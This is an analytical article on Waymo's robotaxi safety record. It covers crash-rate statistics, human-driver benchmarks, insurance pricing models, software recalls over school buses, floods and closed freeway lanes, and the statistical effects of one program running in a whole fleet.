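The rule of three assumes that λ is constant, but Waymo regularly updates its software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites 170.7 million rider-only miles in four cities by December 2025. By June 2026 the total for those cities was about 263 million, so the fleet was adding roughly 15 million miles a month. If a release stays in use for a month and nobody dies, its own record shows only that it causes less than one death per 5 million miles, a limit at least 14 times the human rate.

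Miles driven with earlier releases still provide some evidence about the safety of a new one, since most of the software usually stays the same. But an update can add a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses only after a release dated August 2025, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

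Insurers have to put a number on this uncertainty. To price the risk in a given city, Jang combines that city's crash record with evidence from elsewhere. In simplified form:

estimate = Z × (rate in this city) + (1 − Z) × (rate predicted from other evidence)

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the city accumulates data. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang found weights of 0.12 to 0.46. Even at the highest weight, more than half of the estimate came from outside the city. In the full model, Jang also lets the risk change with each release, because an update can change a whole fleet at once, while a population of human drivers changes gradually.

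The model predicts the risk in a new city partly from how closely the city resembles those where the cars already drive, in features such as road layout and number of pedestrians. Jang calculates that Waymo would have to operate in about 12 cities before the data could show whether this measure of resemblance improves the predictions.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

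| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused. The 95% figure is less precise than it looks because it is based on only three serious crashes. By a standard calculation for rare events, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Chance is still very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

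Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three individual cities because its cars had none there. The rule of three gives the highest serious-crash rate consistent with each city's record.

| City | Rider-only miles | Human rate per million miles | Highest plausible Waymo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

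Waymo's record on serious crashes is clearly better than the human rate in Los Angeles and barely better in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's having none could easily be luck. The evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries overall in Atlanta is much stronger, because injuries are common enough to compare.

At the national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance. That rate is a poor standard for Waymo's record because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo's serious-injury category also combines deaths with nonfatal injuries.

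### How the human benchmark works

Comparing raw crash counts for Waymo and human drivers would be unfair to Waymo. Companies that operate driverless cars must report even slight contact that causes damage, while NHTSA estimates that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes go unreported to police. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

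Waymo's researchers therefore start with police records of injury and airbag crashes, and with estimates of how far people drive in the same cities. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. To allow for injuries that police never recorded, they divide the number of injury crashes by 0.68. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly better than they are.

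The correction for unreported injuries is uncertain because it is a national estimate and reporting differs between cities. Without it, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

A second adjustment accounts for location. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. Waymo weights the human figures this way to match where its own cars drive. The human injury rate in the benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

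In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Kusano and other researchers applied this approach to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They compared 11 types of crash and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo selects and publishes these figures itself and has an interest in the result. But it lists the federal report number of every crash, so outsiders can repeat the count. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison in 2026. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. That is lower than Waymo's 82%, but the two figures measure different things, and the IIHS total includes crashes that hurt nobody.

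*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) accepts that crashes per mile are better evidence than raw counts, but points out that the comparison still depends on the benchmark, the geography and the operating conditions. For example, a fleet that stays off the road in the worst storms may avoid crashes that remain in the human records. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars later made some of their worst known mistakes.

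Average human drivers may also be too low a standard, since they include people who are drunk and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Insurance data partly address this objection. Jang's pricing study cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars, which resulted in nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the general population of vehicles and 86% lower than for the newest vehicles. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower. The newest vehicles still had ordinary drivers, so the analysis does not compare Waymo with only sober, attentive people.

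Empty robotaxis complicate injury comparisons because they have no occupants who could be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Using federal reports from 2021 to 2024, Jang compared driverless vehicles' more serious crashes with similar crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless vehicle was carrying passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap.

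If that ratio applied to Waymo's current record and every car had carried passengers, the injury rate might have been about 1.05 per million miles instead of 0.67. That would still be 72% below the human rate. This rough estimate is based on only 167 driverless crashes, and trips with passengers may follow different routes from trips without them.

### Which crashes driverless cars avoid

Waymo's improvement varies greatly between types of crash. The table shows those in which someone was injured.

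| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those expected from human drivers. Cummings treated a similar share in California's 2023 data as a warning sign. But Waymo has a lower rate of rear-end injury crashes than human drivers, and these crashes make up a larger share because its rates for other crash types are even further below the human rates.

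Waymo could still be causing some of these crashes by braking too sharply. Jang used federal reports from all operators of driverless vehicles to examine which vehicle hit the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This ratio would make automated vehicles look safer than they are if their braking caused other drivers to hit them. Jang checked how often the vehicles were stationary at impact and found no sign of this, but that evidence is only indirect.

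Jang mainly compares how driverless vehicles' crashes and human drivers' crashes divide into types. This doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. Jang used a language model to sort the written reports by crash type, then compared the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of driverless vehicles' crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%.

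The single-vehicle result is the firmer of the two because the language model's known errors made it harder to detect. The model assigned the right crash type only 74% of the time overall, and Jang could not measure its accuracy for turning crashes separately. Its classifications also tended to follow the operators' accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven that way, so Jang based the rear-end analysis on the recorded points of contact.

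### School buses and floods

Waymo's recalls give a different picture from its crash statistics. In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

The cause was a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that the stopped Waymo was in the bus's way and moved the car forward. NHTSA's recall report lists 12 police citations between September 25 and November 14 but no collisions. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17 and filed the recall in December.

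NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is withheld from the published document, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

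Waymo noticed the first case in September 2025 and finished the update eight weeks later. Most of the incidents came after the update, but this does not show that the cars got worse, because the later period was much longer and the fleet was growing. Still, if the update had removed the cause completely, there would have been no later incidents, so either some of the original fault remained or the cars had another one.

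Flooding led to a second recall, in May 2026. On April 20 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from faster roads when flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent fix.

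### Closed freeway lanes

The June 2026 recall concerned roadworks on freeways, where Waymos had driven into closed areas in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the six Phoenix cases to the cars' failure to recognise ramp-closure signs. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones on one day. The report attributes those incidents to the cars' efforts to avoid other freeway hazards, a failure to recognise the roadworks, or both.

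Waymo had updated all 3,871 vehicles by the end of June. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might already be inside a closed area. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help.

Waymo's cars had more closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing the traffic behind them. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that a software update on November 6, three days before the last three incidents, was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

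California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision: the attempt to pass the police and the entry of three cars into roadworks on Highway 101. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to November 5, so these may or may not be the three cars recorded on November 9. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

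Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. The other covers junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for the second recall on November 6.

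Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which matches the number in the June recall and may have come from it. The higher figure is more plausible because the fleet had grown and the new recalls also include Waymo's latest generation of vehicles. All these figures count the vehicles that share the software, whereas the November recall lists only 11 closed-lane entries.

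### Failures to recognise and failures to respond

The recalls involve different kinds of mistake, although news reports often group them together.

| Situation | What the car recognised | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | the stopped bus | it gave priority to getting out of the bus's way |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | water that might be too deep | it slowed but did not stop |
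| Phoenix roadworks, April 2026 | not the closure signs | it drove past them |
| Bay Area roadworks, May 2026 | possibly the roadworks | it may have given priority to avoiding other hazards |
| Police directing traffic, 2026 | the officer's directions | it did not keep following them when the officer was out of view |

More labelled pictures of closure signs might have prevented the Phoenix cases, but they would not have helped with the flood, because the car had already detected the water. The mistake there was in how the system weighed the danger of continuing against the drawbacks of stopping, as it was in Uber's braking rules before the Tempe crash.

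The school bus case falls between the two. The software recognised the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do next, and a reasonable rule against blocking buses then led the software to act dangerously. Waymo changed the rule so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way. The case with the police officer is closer to a failure of memory. Uber's software also discarded useful information about a person's movements, and Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian under the car.

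This distinction affects the argument for broader training. A vision-language model, such as the one in Waymo's driving system, may help a car understand an unusual sign or a flooded street. But it will not make the car stop if the rest of the system gives that information too little weight.

### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Like the average loss in training, an injury rate depends mostly on common situations and is hardly affected by failures in rare ones. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes at intersections over the total distance Waymo has driven, so avoiding nearly all of those greatly lowers the rate.

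Suppose a driverless car meets an unusual road layout once every 100,000 miles and mishandles it one time in ten, while people mishandle it one time in 1,000. The car is then 100 times worse than people at that layout. If 1% of its mistakes injure someone, a fleet driving 271 million miles would make about 270 mistakes and cause about three injury crashes. Without those crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would rise only from 82.1% to 82.4%.

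The closed-lane entries did not affect Waymo's injury statistics at all, because nobody was hurt. That is reassuring about the harm so far but proves little about the risk to road crews. By the rule of three, 11 entries without an injury are consistent with an injury rate of up to about 24% per entry. (The simple 3/n gives 27%, which is slightly too high for such a small number.)

Errors on a specific hazard are best measured per encounter with that hazard. To show that a car wrongly enters a closed lane less than once in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. The recall reports do not include the number of school buses or lane closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the report contains no figures, so readers cannot tell whether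 Waymo's cars or human drivers do this more often.

### One program in thousands of cars

Human drivers make different mistakes, whereas Waymo's cars share their software. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a confusing lane closure in one night. If each human driver independently has a 1% chance of entering the closed lane, the number who do will average ten and usually fall between four and 16. Now suppose the vehicles are a fleet whose software has a 1% chance of misreading the layout that night, and that every car will then make the same mistake. The average is still ten, but on 99 nights out of 100 no car enters the closed lane, and on the other night all 1,000 do.

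Real cases are less extreme, because cars approach from different angles and in different traffic, and bad signs can confuse many people too. But the 13 roadworks cases behind the June recall happened on just three days: one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. If one robotaxi drives through a road crew's cones, the crew has reason to expect that another will too.

Shared errors also weaken the statistics. The rule of three treats each mile as an independent test, but 1,000 cars passing the same cones provide much less information than 1,000 cars passing different ones. The usual margins of error for crash rates also assume independence, and will be too narrow if crashes cluster. This matters more for a rare fault that could affect the whole fleet on the same day than for Waymo's ordinary injury crashes, which are spread over many places and often begin with another driver's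 mistake.

A shared program also has advantages. Waymo could withdraw all its cars from freeways at once, which no authority could do with a group of human drivers who had a bad habit. An update reaches every car, whether it corrects a fault or introduces one, as happened in August 2025.

### Why Tesla's figures do not settle the argument

A comparison between Waymo and Tesla does not show whether a layered system or a single end-to-end network is safer. Tesla publishes the distance its cars travel per crash with driver assistance switched on, but a person supervises most of that driving, so the figures measure the software and the driver together.

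Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. If drivers catch 99% of these mistakes, the cars crash once per million miles. If they catch 99.9%, the same software crashes once per 10 million miles. Nobody can work out from the crash rate alone how the car would perform without a driver. A very reliable system may also make drivers less ready to intervene.

The kinds of road differ too. Driver-assistance miles include a lot of freeway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. Companies may also define a crash differently. A company that counts only crashes in which an airbag deployed will report far fewer than one that counts every crash reported to the police.

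Raw federal crash reports are also poor evidence of how safe a system is. Tesla accounts for most of the reports about driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the number of Teslas on the road rather than to a higher risk per mile. Jang notes that only a few operators of driverless vehicles publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

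Even with complete figures for both companies' driverless miles on the same streets, researchers could not tell whether software design caused a difference in crashes. Waymo also uses lidar, detailed maps and remote assistants, and any of these could explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to run both kinds of software on the same vehicles, with the same sensors and support, in the same places.
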